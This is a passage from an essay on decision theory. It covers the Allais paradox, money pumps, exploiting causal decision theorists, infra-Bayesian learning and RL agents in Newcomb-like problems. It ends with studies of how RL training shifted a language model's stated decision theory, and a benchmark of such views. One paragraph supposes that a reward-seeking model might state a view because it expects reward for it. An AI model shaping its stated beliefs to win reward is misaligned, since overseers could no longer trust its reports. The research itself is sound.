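These theorems don't show that anyone *ought* to satisfy the axioms. They also don't settle the choice between EDT and CDT, because each has its own representation theorem. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved one for Jeffrey's version of expected utility in the 1960s, and Joyce proved one for CDT in 1999. Choosing between the two theories this way means choosing between their axioms, which differ over what it means to suppose that one performs an act.

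### The Allais paradox

The French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which many people break the independence axiom. In the usual dollar version, you draw one of 100 numbered tickets. You choose between A and B, and then, for a separate draw, between C and D.

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
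| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people choose A, because it makes them rich for certain, and D, because a 10% chance of $5 million looks better than an 11% chance of $1 million. But as Weber points out in *Effects of losses and event splitting on the Allais paradox*, the second pair is just the first pair with an 89% chance of $1 million removed from both sides. If U is the agent's utility function, preferring A to B means that

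0.11 × U($1 million) > 0.10 × U($5 million) + 0.01 × U(nothing)

and preferring D to C means exactly the reverse. No utilities make both true, however cautious the agent is about money.

A principle conflicts with a pair of verdicts, so either the principle or at least one of the verdicts must be rejected. Allais thought the choices reasonable and the principle wrong. Savage made the same choices when Allais put a problem like this to him in Paris in 1952. After thinking it over, he changed his mind about one of the choices and wrote that he had corrected an error.

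A defender of the axioms can also redescribe the outcomes. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million may feel much worse than getting nothing after an 11% chance. If the agent cares about that difference, the table should list them as two outcomes instead of one, and her choices then break no axiom. But someone who can divide outcomes without limit can make any choices fit the axioms, so the axioms no longer rule anything out.

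### Do people give up the axiom or the choice?

In 1974 Slovic and Tversky tested whether other people would follow Savage. They gave 29 participants a version of Allais's choices, showed each one an argument for the pattern they had not chosen, and let them choose again. Violating Savage's principle remained the most common response. The group was small, and the choices were hypothetical.

Economists later repeated the experiment with real payments and 147 people at the University of Osnabrück. Of the 60 who had violated the principle, 32 followed it after reading Savage's argument. Of the 87 who had followed it, 33 violated it after reading Allais's. The number of violations therefore rose only from 60 to 61. The researchers might have concluded that reflection leads people to accept the principle if they had presented only Savage's argument, or the opposite if they had presented only Allais's.

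Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, presented no arguments to their 110 participants, who were mostly undergraduates. Participants first saw a series of abstract rules, with coloured circles standing for unknown gambles, and decided whether to let each rule choose for them or to make the choice themselves. They then chose between actual gambles. If a participant broke a rule they had selected, the researchers showed the two decisions side by side, and the participant could drop the rule, change the choices, do both or change nothing.

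Six of the rules were standard axioms, and about 85% of participants selected each one. Six others were reversed versions of these axioms, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, choose C over A". Only about 10% selected those, so participants weren't simply agreeing with every rule they saw. When their choices conflicted with an axiom, participants changed the choices to fit it in 47% of cases and gave up the axiom in 13%. Nielsen and Rehbeck infer that many violations are mistakes by people's own standards.

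The results for independence, the axiom violated in the Allais paradox, are much weaker. In the laboratory, 83% of participants selected it, but three-quarters of them then broke it at least once. The researchers also tested independence online with 500 people.

| Rule in conflict with the choices | Left the conflict | Dropped the rule | Changed the choices to fit | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence, laboratory | 47% | 16% | 34% | 3% |
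| Independence reversed, laboratory | 38% | 28% | 24% | 10% |
| Independence, online | 40% | 24% | 31% | 5% |
| Independence reversed, online | 41% | 22% | 31% | 6% |

The last two rows are almost identical. Online participants who had selected a rule were as willing to change their choices for a nonsensical version of the axiom as for the axiom itself, so we can learn little from their revisions about what they found compelling. The more reflective participants did not behave like Savage either. Those who scored above average on a test of resisting tempting wrong answers dropped the axiom about as often as they changed their choices (30% against 27%), while those who scored below average changed their choices more often than they dropped the axiom (36% against 17%).

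Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the laboratory data one axiom at a time. They found that people corrected their choices more often for the real axiom than for its reversal in only two cases: transitivity, and the rule that if you choose an option from three, you should still choose it when one of the others becomes unavailable. A new experiment with 451 people confirmed the result for the second rule.

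This doesn't show that people reject the other four axioms. One of them is stochastic dominance, the rule that you should take a gamble if, for every prize, it gives you at least as good a chance of winning that prize or a better one. Of Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants, 90% selected it, the most for any axiom. Yet 85% of those who selected it broke it, and they left the conflict unresolved about half the time, although hardly anybody would defend choosing the worse gamble. Bayle and colleagues suggest that people may fail to see that they have broken the more complicated rules, even when shown the conflict.

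The experiments also differ in what they ask people to reflect on. *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk* (2026) contrasts teaching axioms in abstract terms, as Nielsen and Rehbeck did, with confronting people directly, as in Osnabrück. Someone who accepts independence when it is about coloured circles may not have thought of a case in which it means giving up a guaranteed million. Asking people why they chose as they did would help. Mongin (2017) recommends returning to a short series of papers from the 1970s, inspired by Allais, in which experimenters asked subjects for their reasons and drew conclusions about rationality from them. If a participant keeps A and D because she values certainty, her choice is evidence against the axiom in a way that a confused participant's choice is not.

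### A case against causal dominance

Philosophers also use verdicts to attack principles that nearly all their colleagues accept. The usual argument for two-boxing relies on causal dominance, the principle that an agent shouldn't choose an act if another turns out better in every state she can't affect. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells accept two-boxing but think this principle is false.

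Spencer and Wells begin with a predictor called the Frustrater. An agent can take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. If the Frustrater predicted that she would take one of the boxes, he put $100 in the other. If he predicted the envelope, he put $50 in each box. The boxes always hold $100 between them, so CDT values at least one of them at $50 or more and never recommends the envelope. Spencer and Wells think she should take the envelope. In their everyday version, a commuter knows that one of two highways is slightly faster than the ferry today and the other is far slower, and she has good reason to think that other drivers reason as she does. Whichever highway she picks will probably be the jammed one, so she should take the ferry.

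A second case turns this into an objection to dominance. The agent presses a white or a black button, with either hand, and gets whatever is in the box of that colour. One box holds $100 and the other is empty, and she gets an extra $5 for using her right hand. The Semi-Frustrater tried to put the $100 in the box she wouldn't choose, but he scanned only half of her brain. He is right about 90% of right-handed presses and 50% of left-handed ones.

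| | $100 is in the white box | $100 is in the black box |
|---|---|---|
| White button, right hand | $105 | $5 |
| White button, left hand | $100 | $0 |
| Black button, right hand | $5 | $105 |
| Black button, left hand | $0 | $100 |

Wherever the money is, pressing a given button with the right hand pays $5 more than pressing it with the left. But people who use their right hand win $15 on average, while those who use their left win $50. Spencer and Wells hold that the player should use her left hand.

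A one-boxer will ask why the same reasoning doesn't apply to Newcomb's problem. Spencer and Wells answer that CDT can guide an agent in Newcomb's problem but not in this game. Someone who is sure she will two-box can still see that two-boxing gets her the most. In this game, whatever she expects to do, another option looks better. For example, if she is sure she will press the white button with her right hand, she thinks the money is probably in the black box. Spencer and Wells therefore require agents to follow CDT only when they can know both what they will choose and that it is best by CDT's standard. They add that every player in this game faces $105 in total, so the left-handers' better results can't come from more favorable circumstances, as they think the one-boxers' do.

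This answer is principled, but the left-handed act still has the same weakness. An agent who is sure she will press white with her left hand also knows that using her right hand would get her $5 more. A defender of dominance can insist on the $5, just as a two-boxer insists on the $1,000. The case can therefore persuade only someone who already feels that the $5 isn't worth it.

### Money pumps

Exploitation arguments try to show what goes wrong when an agent breaks an axiom. The simplest is the *money pump*. Suppose someone prefers an apple to a banana, a banana to a cherry, and a cherry to an apple, and will pay a cent for any trade she prefers. She starts with an apple. She pays a cent to swap it for a cherry, another to swap the cherry for a banana, and a third to swap the banana for an apple. She ends up with an apple again but has three cents less, and the trader can repeat the process.

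The argument assumes that she considers each offer separately. If she foresees the whole series, she may refuse the first trade. The argument also assumes that her preferences stay the same between offers, which Schwarz denies in the case of Paul and his two buttons.

Similarly, a *Dutch book* is a set of deals that together guarantee the agent a loss, even though she finds each one acceptable when it is offered.

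### An offer that CDT accepts

*Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) presents an exploitation argument against CDT. A seller offers two boxes for $1 each, and a buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she predicted he would not buy. Both buyer and seller think her prediction has a 75% chance of being right.

Any box the buyer chooses holds $3 only if the seller was wrong. EDT therefore values a purchase at 0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25 and recommends buying nothing.

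Under CDT, the buyer uses his present beliefs about what is already in the boxes. Let *p₁*, *p₂* and *p₀* be his probabilities that she predicted he would buy the first box, the second box and neither. Then

chance that the first box holds $3 = p₀ + p₂

chance that the second box holds $3 = p₀ + p₁

The three probabilities add up to 1, so these two chances add up to 1 + p₀, and at least one of them must be a half or more. He therefore expects to gain at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 from buying that box, so he buys. After buying, he learns from his own choice and agrees with the seller that the box is 75% likely to be empty. He now values it at 75 cents, less than the dollar he paid.

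Further deliberation doesn't help the buyer. In Egan's case, deliberation left Paul very unlikely to press the button, but here at least one box looks worth more than it costs, whatever the buyer expects to do. Even if he is certain to buy and equally inclined towards each box, each looks worth 50 cents more than its price.

A causal decision theorist may object that the 25-cent loss is an average calculated the way EDT would. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add an earlier step that makes the loss certain. The seller made her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday she offers not to come back if the buyer pays her 20 cents. The buyer can't commit to refusing the boxes, and he knows he will follow CDT on Tuesday and buy one. On Monday, CDT treats Tuesday's choice like any other future event, so he expects it to cost him 25 cents. So he pays the 20 cents, though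 he could have kept his money by refusing both offers.

In a standard Dutch book, the bookmaker knows no more than the victim, whereas this seller has made a prediction. But the seller would profit just as much if a third party filled the boxes and handed them over closed.

### Replies on behalf of CDT

The seller can profit even if her predictions are only slightly better than chance, which matters because some defenders of CDT may doubt that anyone could predict them so well. If she is right 55% of the time, she can put $2.10 in the box she thinks the buyer won't buy. Using CDT, he expects to gain at least 5 cents, but he loses about 5 cents on average. People are predictable enough for this. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention a rock-paper-scissors program that had played about 2.2 million rounds against human visitors by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost. If the buyer is a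 deterministic program, a seller who has its source code can predict it perfectly.

The buyer could make himself unpredictable by tossing a coin, but CDT never strictly prefers this and permits it only when the two boxes look equally good to him. The seller can also say that she will empty both boxes if she sees him toss a coin. Tossing it would then cause him to lose money, so CDT would rule it out.

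Another reply is that CDT was never meant for such situations, so they are an unfair test of it. Two-boxers can't easily say this, because the offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which CDT's supporters regard as its best case. The offer is also riskier to ignore than Newcomb's problem, since anyone who can predict a CDT agent can make money by offering it, while nobody gains by setting up Newcomb's boxes.

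Causal decision theorists have a better answer to the 20-cent loss. On Monday the buyer can choose only whether to pay. He can't choose to refuse both offers, because he can't control what he will do on Tuesday. Every theory discussed here recommends paying to avoid a bad choice that he is sure to make. CDT also recommends that he pay, before a brain scan, to bind himself to one-box, and EDT recommends something similar before he sees into transparent boxes. Few philosophers think either recommendation refutes the theory. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that in those examples the change of view is explained by something that happens in between, either the scan or his seeing what is in the boxes. Nothing happens between Monday and Tuesday, so the buyer disagrees with his earlier self while knowing exactly what he knew before.

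One could change CDT so that on Tuesday the buyer keeps to the policy he would have chosen on Monday. He then saves his 20 cents, but he still loses money when the seller simply turns up with the boxes. The change also makes CDT's answers depend on trivial details. Suppose an agent decides on Thursday whether to eat a peppermint, a predictor scans her brain on Friday, and she faces Newcomb's problem on Saturday. If she keeps to the policy that looked best at her first decision, she one-boxes, because the scan had not yet happened. Without the peppermint decision, her first decision comes after the scan, so she two-boxes.

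Requiring an act to be ratifiable doesn't help either, because no option is ratifiable, including buying nothing. When no act is ratifiable, Schwarz would usually recommend a stable state of indecision. But he has found problems in which no state of indecision is stable, and he isn't sure what to say about them.

The most promising repair drops the assumption that the buyer has a single set of probabilities. He might instead have several, including one on which the first box is probably empty and another on which the second is. He values each act by the set on which it does worst, and picks the act with the highest value. If a box could have as little as a 25% chance of holding the money, buying it is worth −$0.25 on the worst set. Buying nothing is worth $0 on every set, so he declines. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is better by $1,000 on every set, so he still two-boxes. This *maxmin*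 rule keeps causal dominance and avoids the loss. Its drawback is that he sometimes refuses both sides of a bet, although at least one side is fair or better on any single set of probabilities.

Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that orthodox CDT must be substantially revised or abandoned. Abram Demski had already argued in *Dutch-Booking CDT* that one can exploit a CDT agent when its causal expectations differ from its evidential ones, though he didn't rigorously specify which problems this works for. Some exploitation arguments count against EDT, however. In 2015, Conitzer published a Dutch book against EDT agents who wake with no memory of having woken before.

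These arguments still rest on the verdict that nobody should pay 20 cents for nothing. That verdict is about as secure as a verdict can be, and two-boxers share it. The dispute is now about whether the Monday buyer and the Tuesday buyer count as one agent who should have coordinated.

### Briggs and the voting paradox

To study whether any procedure could satisfy everyone, Briggs treated a decision rule as a vote among the agent's possible future selves. MathWorld's *Voting Paradoxes* illustrates the difficulty with three voters who rank three candidates in the orders ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority's preferences therefore form a cycle, even though each voter's ranking is consistent.

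One can build a decision with the same structure. Suppose a predictor who is never wrong has set these payoffs:

| | She foresaw A | She foresaw B | She foresaw C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose A | $2 | $3 | $1 |
| Choose B | $1 | $2 | $3 |
| Choose C | $3 | $1 | $2 |

The self who has chosen A is sure that the predictor foresaw A, so she wishes she had chosen C and is glad she didn't choose B. A plausible principle ranks one act above another if you would think it the better of the two whichever of them you had chosen. In Newcomb's problem this favours two-boxing, because one-boxers and two-boxers can agree that taking both boxes would get them $1,000 more. In the present case, the selves who choose A and B both think A better than B, the selves who choose B and C both think B better than C, and the selves who choose C and A both think C better than A. These judgments form a cycle, so anyone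 who wants a consistent ranking has to restrict the principle.

Briggs's result is more general. According to a participant in the forum discussion *Decision-theoretic paradoxes as voting paradoxes*, Briggs identifies two conditions that any adequate decision theory would have to meet and proves that no theory can meet both. EDT, CDT, Wedgwood's theory and any successor therefore cannot be fully adequate. The conditions conflict only when the agent's opinion about which act is best would depend on which act they chose. Briggs argues that the tickle defence removes this problem in a wide range of situations.

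Critics in the discussion questioned the conditions. One objected that a future self's approval is a poor guide, since someone who takes up a harmful drug may be glad that she did. Another participant answered that Briggs is concerned with choices that change what the agent believes, not what she wants. Someone also suggested that the paradox might disappear, as some voting paradoxes do, if the selves could put a number on how much better they thought one act was. The reply was that the theorem already applies to agents who have such numbers, so supplying them isn't enough to escape it. A third complaint was that the result doesn't separate CDT from a perverse theory that always picks the worst act. That is true but a weak objection, because Briggs proposed the conditions as necessary for a good theory and didn't claim they were sufficient.

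An impossibility theorem helps philosophers use the method of cases by showing that no theory can satisfy two conditions together. A case where a theory violates one of them is then not by itself a reason to prefer a rival, because the rival must also violate at least one of them in some case. But the theorem doesn't show which condition matters less, and philosophers will probably decide that by looking at the cases.

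### Guarantees across a class of environments

Learning theorists often judge a procedure by its *regret*, which is how much less reward it gets than the best available policy would have. A low-regret guarantee covers every problem in a stated class, so nobody has to judge each problem separately. The usual Bayesian guarantees require one of the agent's hypotheses to describe the world exactly, which is hard to meet when the world contains other agents, some of whom may be simulating this one.

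The AI safety researcher Vanessa Kosoy and her collaborator Alexander Appel began publishing an alternative called infra-Bayesianism in 2020. It develops the maxmin idea into a theory of learning. A hypothesis is now a *set* of possible environments. It might say that every second coin in a series will land heads and leave the others open. The value of a policy π under a hypothesis H is its expected utility in the worst environment that H allows:

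V(π, H) = the minimum, over environments *e* in H, of the expected utility of π in *e*

regret(π, H) = the highest value that any policy has under H, minus V(π, H)

A class of hypotheses is *learnable* if some way of choosing brings the average regret close to zero for every hypothesis in the class, provided the agent cares enough about the distant future. If one of those hypotheses is true, an agent who chooses this way will end up doing about as well as anyone could be sure of doing under that hypothesis. She doesn't need to know in advance which hypothesis is true, or to have a complete description of the world.

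The guarantee is about long-run averages. It can't cover environments with traps, where a single early mistake does permanent harm, because an agent has to try things to learn. So it doesn't help someone choosing once between a box with a bomb and a box that costs $100.

The agent's choice also depends on how the problem is formulated. In Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor, if the hypothesis allows both a full box and an empty box whatever the agent does, the worst case is $0 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing. An agent who judges by the worst case therefore two-boxes, like the buyer with several sets of probabilities. For problems with predictors, Kosoy and Appel assign the agent an infinite reward, which they call Nirvana, if she does something the predictor didn't foresee. Such an outcome can't be the worst case, so the calculation in effect ignores it.

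| | Box full | Box empty | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-boxing, mistakes allowed | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Two-boxing, mistakes allowed | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| One-boxing, mistakes excluded | $1,000,000 | Nirvana | $1,000,000 |
| Two-boxing, mistakes excluded | Nirvana | $1,000 | $1,000 |

She one-boxes when mistakes are excluded. The decision rule is the same in all four rows, and the mathematics is equally sound in both versions. One-boxers will say that the lower rows describe the problem correctly, and two-boxers will say that the upper rows do. They already had this disagreement before any theorem was proved.

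### How much judgment is left

Proofs reduce the number of verdicts a decision theorist needs. Someone who accepts the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms doesn't have to consult her intuitions about each new gamble, and she can discover that two of her opinions conflict before a trader exploits the conflict. In *How to not do decision theory backwards*, DiGiovanni gives the example of Russell and Isaacs (2021), who argue for capping utility by showing that someone who maximises expected utility without a cap violates a form of the sure-thing principle. Their argument doesn't rely on anyone's reluctance to gamble on a minuscule chance of utopia.

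The argument is only as strong as that principle, and many people who have heard the case for a form of it still violate it in the Allais paradox. An axiom makes a claim about every possible choice, so it is at least as vulnerable to a single convincing counterexample as any theory that follows from it. We still have to look at cases when we argue from axioms, because that is how we discover what an axiom commits us to. Most of the participants who selected independence in the laboratory then violated it when they saw actual gambles.

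Some axioms hold up better than others when people reflect on their violations. People who break transitivity tend to correct themselves, and a money pump gives them a further, though limited, reason to do so. There is no comparable record of people correcting violations of independence. The support that a representation theorem gives expected utility should therefore be assessed axiom by axiom. Replacing independence with weaker conditions, as the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler did in 1989, yields a representation theorem for the maxmin rule instead.

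Regret guarantees require a judgment about which class of problems to consider. That judgment is hard to make neutrally if the question is which act is rational, for much the same reason that no neutral score exists. An engineer can choose the class more easily because it depends on facts about her system. She can find out whether the people who deal with the system will be able to read its code, whether it will face the same choice many times, and whether a bad first choice can be undone. If her system falls outside the class that a theorem covers, the guarantee doesn't apply, and she will have to test the system instead.

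## Experiments with learning agents and language models

An engineer without a theorem to rely on can build an agent, let it learn, and see how it chooses. The result shows what such agents do, but not which act is rational. Researchers have also begun to ask language models for verdicts on the thought experiments themselves. Both kinds of result can look like independent evidence about decision procedures, so it matters how the agents and models came to choose or answer as they do.

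### What a learner settles on

In a common form of reinforcement learning (RL), an agent learns by trial and error. It keeps a running estimate of the reward each action brings, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally tries another. Designers normally assume that the agent's surroundings respond only to what it does. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) drops that assumption and lets rewards also depend on the agent's policy, meaning the probabilities with which it takes each action.

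Their everyday example is a trial in which a self-driving car drives carefully on some days and aggressively on others, chosen at random. Other drivers can't tell which day is which, so they treat the car the same way every day, and careful driving comes out ahead because it prevents accidents. If such cars were common and everyone knew that they always drove carefully, people would cut in front of them, and journeys would take much longer than the trial suggested. The trial didn't measure this effect because it compared single days of driving while the car's reputation stayed the same.

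Their version of Newcomb's problem works similarly. The predictor knows how likely the agent is to one-box, but not what it will do on a particular occasion. If the agent one-boxes with probability *p*, the opaque box holds 10 with probability *p*, and the other box always holds 5. One-boxing then averages 10*p* and two-boxing averages 10*p* + 5, so the agent averages 5 + 5*p* overall.

| Agent's chance of one-boxing | Average when it one-boxes | Average when it two-boxes | Overall average |
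|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 90% | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 50% | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0% | 0 | 5 | 5 |

An agent that always one-boxed would earn the most. But whenever this learner tries two-boxing, it gets 5 more than it would have got by one-boxing, so it two-boxes more and more often, and its average falls from 10 to 5.

Bell and colleagues prove that if a learner of this kind settles on a policy, that policy is ratifiable. Here this means that, given that the agent has the policy, no action would bring a higher reward than the ones it takes. In this version of Newcomb's problem, only two-boxing is ratifiable. The proof requires the agent to keep experimenting. An agent that stops trying two-boxing can go on one-boxing forever, because it never learns that two-boxing would bring a higher reward.

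Some learning agents never settle on a policy. In Death in Damascus, the best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose each city half the time. An agent that nearly always takes the action with the higher estimate can't follow this policy, so it keeps switching between the cities. Bell and colleagues also simulated agents that move gradually towards the better-looking action. In an asymmetric version of the case, these agents reliably learned the best mixture if they became decisive slowly enough. They did worse at a form of rock-paper-scissors in which the opponent copies the agent's probabilities and the penalty for losing is ten times the reward for winning. The agents kept drifting among the three moves, and Bell and colleagues suspect, but have not proved, that they would never stop.

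The learner's choice in Newcomb's problem reverses if the predictor can foresee each individual choice. Suppose she is 99% accurate whichever choice the agent makes, and it can't lower her accuracy by randomising. With the usual prizes, one-boxing brings far more on average, so the agent learns to one-box. Bell and colleagues think their version is more realistic for AI, because somebody who has a program's source code may know the probability of each choice without knowing which one the program will make this time.

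The contrast fits Abram Demski's argument in the *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* that an EDT agent learns to two-box once it predicts itself as well as the predictor does. In Bell and colleagues' version, the predictor knows only *p*, which the agent can also know, so a learner that ends up two-boxing isn't necessarily following CDT. Demski adds that an EDT agent might one-box at first if it starts out expecting its actions to be correlated with similar things elsewhere.

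Other researchers have studied learners that assign a value to each whole policy instead of each action. These learners compare the figures in the table's last column, so they learn to one-box. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites Bell and colleagues' result as a reason to evaluate policies more directly. It describes a working agent, in the style of Kosoy and Appel's theory, that plans for the worst case on small problems, including Newcomb-like ones. Nobody has shown that policy-level learning is practical for large systems.

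### Training a language model against its copies

*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* (2026) examines whether rewarding a language model for CDT-like behaviour also changes what it says about decision theory. The researchers trained Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, using the kind of method that developers use to train language models, which adjusts the probabilities of a model's outputs directly. Bell and colleagues did not study such methods.

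They wrote 32 short prompts, each describing a single choice that the model and another copy of it would make at the same time, from the same instructions. In one, two stallholders at a fair each decide whether to hold the standard price or slash it. In another, each copy writes a haiku and a checker looks only at whether it mentions a river. None of the prompts used words such as "prisoner", "cooperate" or "decision theory", though Kimi reliably recognised the structure anyway. The usual payoffs to the model were:

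| | The copy cooperates | The copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| The model cooperates | +1 | −1 |
| The model defects | +2 | 0 |

At each training step, Kimi answered every prompt 16 times. The researchers graded each answer by the average number of points it would earn against the other 15. They then made answers more likely if they scored above the group's average and less likely if they scored below it. After 70 steps, the training had converged on defection.

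We can see why from the payoffs. Suppose a fraction *c* of a large group cooperates. Then

average for a cooperator = c × 1 + (1 − c) × (−1) = 2c − 1

average for a defector = c × 2 + (1 − c) × 0 = 2c

average for the group = c × (2c − 1) + (1 − c) × 2c = c

| Share who cooperate | Cooperator's average | Defector's average | Group's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
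| 10% | −0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

A defector is always one point ahead of a cooperator, so whenever the group contains both, the training favours defection. As cooperation disappears, the group's average falls from 1 to 0. (About half of the prompts the researchers printed in full offer a defector +10 instead of +2. The group's average is then 9c − 8c², which is highest when a little over half of the group cooperates. Defectors are still always ahead, so the average ends at 0 there too.)

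The sample answers show the change. In its answer about the market stall at the first step, Kimi notes that slashing the price is better whatever the other stallholder does. After going back and forth, it concludes that identical copies will make identical choices, so it should hold the price. By step 70, it mentions the copy but slashes the price anyway, reasoning that both copies will see that slashing is dominant.

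### How the grading decides the outcome

Some readers of the experiment thought the training must have gone badly wrong because it lowered the average reward. Others replied that standard methods do this in such games. The average reward falls because the model's opponents change along with it. Against a fixed opponent, the trained model does better. It would earn 1.8 against the 90% cooperator it replaced, while another 90% cooperator would earn only 0.9.

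The grading compares two answers while holding everyone else's answers fixed, as CDT does with acts. Without changing the game or its payoffs, one could instead compare whole models by making several slightly different versions of Kimi, letting each play against its own copies, and keeping the version with the highest score. A version that cooperates with probability *c* earns *c*, so with the usual payoffs this procedure favours full cooperation. Greene's two imagined experiments differ in the same way, because one varies the act after the prediction and the other varies the theory before it.

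One commenter suggested that selecting whole models could teach a model to pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, because the trainer can estimate how likely each version is to pay and reward it accordingly. Another pointed out that selection also happens between populations. If developers keep whichever family of models works best in groups, this could favour cooperators even while training within each group favours defectors, though nobody knows which effect would be stronger.

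A developer could also give both copies their combined score. A cooperator would then average 1 + *c* and a defector *c*, so the training would favour cooperation. Mallen points out in *Alex Mallen's Shortform* that this changes the payoffs but not the decision procedure, since CDT also recommends cooperating when the rewards are pooled. A model trained this way might learn to cooperate with its copies without learning anything that conflicts with CDT.

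Oesterheld (2019) gives a more general result about grading, for an agent that wants the highest possible score from an overseer. The agent uses its own decision theory to pursue the score, but if the overseer scores each act by its expected utility, the overseer's decision theory determines what the score is. Whether such an agent one-boxes or two-boxes may therefore reflect the overseer's theory rather than its own.

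So Kimi's defection can't count as a discovery in favour of CDT. EDT may also recommend defecting. Suppose an agent thinks her copy will cooperate with probability *a* if she cooperates and *b* if she defects. With the usual payoffs, the expected value under EDT is 2a − 1 for cooperating and 2b for defecting. EDT therefore recommends cooperating only if *a* exceeds *b* by more than a half.

If the copies are certain to match, *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, and she should cooperate. But a language model's answers are partly random, so two copies with the same chance of cooperating can answer differently. If she knows that chance exactly, she learns nothing about her copy's answer from her own, and EDT recommends defecting. EDT recommends defecting even if she considers every value from 0% to 100% equally likely. Cooperating would then raise her estimate of the chance that her copy cooperates from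 a half to two-thirds, and defecting would lower it to a third, a gap of only a third.

### From defecting to endorsing CDT

Surprisingly, the training also changed Kimi's answers outside the game. The researchers asked it 1,000 times which decision theory was correct, and it was 3.4 times as likely to name CDT after the training as before. When it named a rival theory, it named FDT or updateless choice more often than EDT.

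They also used the 130 attitude questions in DTBench, a multiple-choice test on decision theory. Twenty-four answers moved from the option that only EDT supports to the one that only CDT supports, and 2 moved the other way. The change extended well beyond the situation in the training, since only 3 of the 24 answers were to questions about prisoner's dilemmas between copies. Of the other questions, 7 involved a predictor, 8 involved several parties, 3 were abstract, and 3 concerned stag hunts, games in which cooperating benefits a player only if the others cooperate too.

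Kimi still answered just under 90% of DTBench's factual questions correctly, and any decline was too small to distinguish from noise. A model's attitude to CDT can evidently change considerably while its ability to apply CDT and EDT stays about the same.

But the new attitude was not very consistent:

| Answer | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| It is irrational to cooperate in a twin prisoner's dilemma | 0 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
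| LessWrong recommends irrational behaviour in a twin prisoner's dilemma | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Agrees more with CDT, after reading that LessWrong users mostly one-box | 118 of 997 | 253 of 998 |

LessWrong's users mostly favour cooperating, so the first two rows conflict. When the question mentioned the forum, Kimi's reasoning tended to conclude that cooperating is rational after all. If a person changed her view like this, we would doubt that she had a settled verdict.

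In the third row, the probability of "CDT" more than doubled with training. The researchers' count doesn't reflect this change because they counted one answer to each benchmark question, and for this question it was "EDT" both before and after training.

It is not clear why the change spread. Kimi's training text presumably contains many passages in which CDT appears alongside defection, so making defection more likely may make support for CDT more likely too. Or training may select for a general way of reasoning that produces the rewarded behaviour. Mallen had argued that a model which seeks reward within each episode of training will probably *behave* as CDT recommends, because training would remove any inclination to sacrifice its own reward for the sake of other episodes. But he warned that such a model needn't endorse CDT when discussing philosophy, since it might expect a reward for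 endorsing EDT.

Researchers could help distinguish these explanations with a control experiment that trains another copy of Kimi on the same 32 prompts but rewards cooperation. If that copy became *less* likely to endorse CDT, we would have good evidence that a model's stated theory follows whatever behaviour its training rewards. One commenter proposed telling the trained model what the training had done, to see whether it would withdraw its new opinion as the product of an illegitimate influence.

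The researchers designed the training to produce the effect with as few resources as possible, and they think it very unlikely that a company would train a model on games so close to the twin prisoner's dilemma. The pressure towards CDT may be much weaker in realistic work with several agents, though there may be far more of that work. They have no good estimate of the overall effect. They propose that one team try to produce the effect in more realistic training while another team tries to prevent it.

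### A benchmark for decision theory

DTBench comes from a team at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. According to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, the benchmark has 537 questions about situations in which an agent's decision is evidence about what similar agents will do. Of these, 407 test skill, for example by asking what EDT would recommend in a given case, and have agreed answers. Guessing gets 40% of them right. The other 130 ask for the model's own view and have no agreed answers.

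*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that Caspar Oesterheld wrote most of the questions and Emery Cooper checked the answers independently. Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, got 98% of the skill questions right, so this half of the test can hardly distinguish the best models any more. The team leaves the attitude questions out of its overall index of reasoning ability, which seems right, since including them would mean deciding which theory is correct.

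*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gives examples of both kinds of question. One is whether Alice, who is about to play the transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem, should buy and wear a sleep mask. A follower of EDT may do better if she can't look. A question about attitudes is whether to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma between exact copies, where one copy chooses first and the other doesn't see the choice.

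Attitude scores are harder to interpret than skill scores. DTBench labels answers as favouring EDT or CDT, but FDT agrees with EDT on nearly all the questions, so a high "EDT" score mainly shows disagreement with CDT. In the comments on *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, a review of Anthropic's report on its model Claude Opus 4.7, a member of the DTBench team explained that it is hard to find cases where FDT clearly differs from updateless EDT.

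Some questions measure more than which decision theory a model favors. In one, an AI assistant notices that a program it is checking will produce an agent that behaves more in line with CDT than with EDT, and the question is whether the assistant must warn the programmer. Opus 4.7 said no all four times. DTBench counts this as a CDT answer, though someone who rejects CDT might also think the assistant had no duty to warn. The team calls such questions confounded, and they accounted for 16 of the 33 answers on which Opus 4.7 did not fully side with EDT. EDT and FDT agree on 13 of the other 17, so in those 13 the model at least partly sided with CDT against both.

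### Stronger models reject CDT more often

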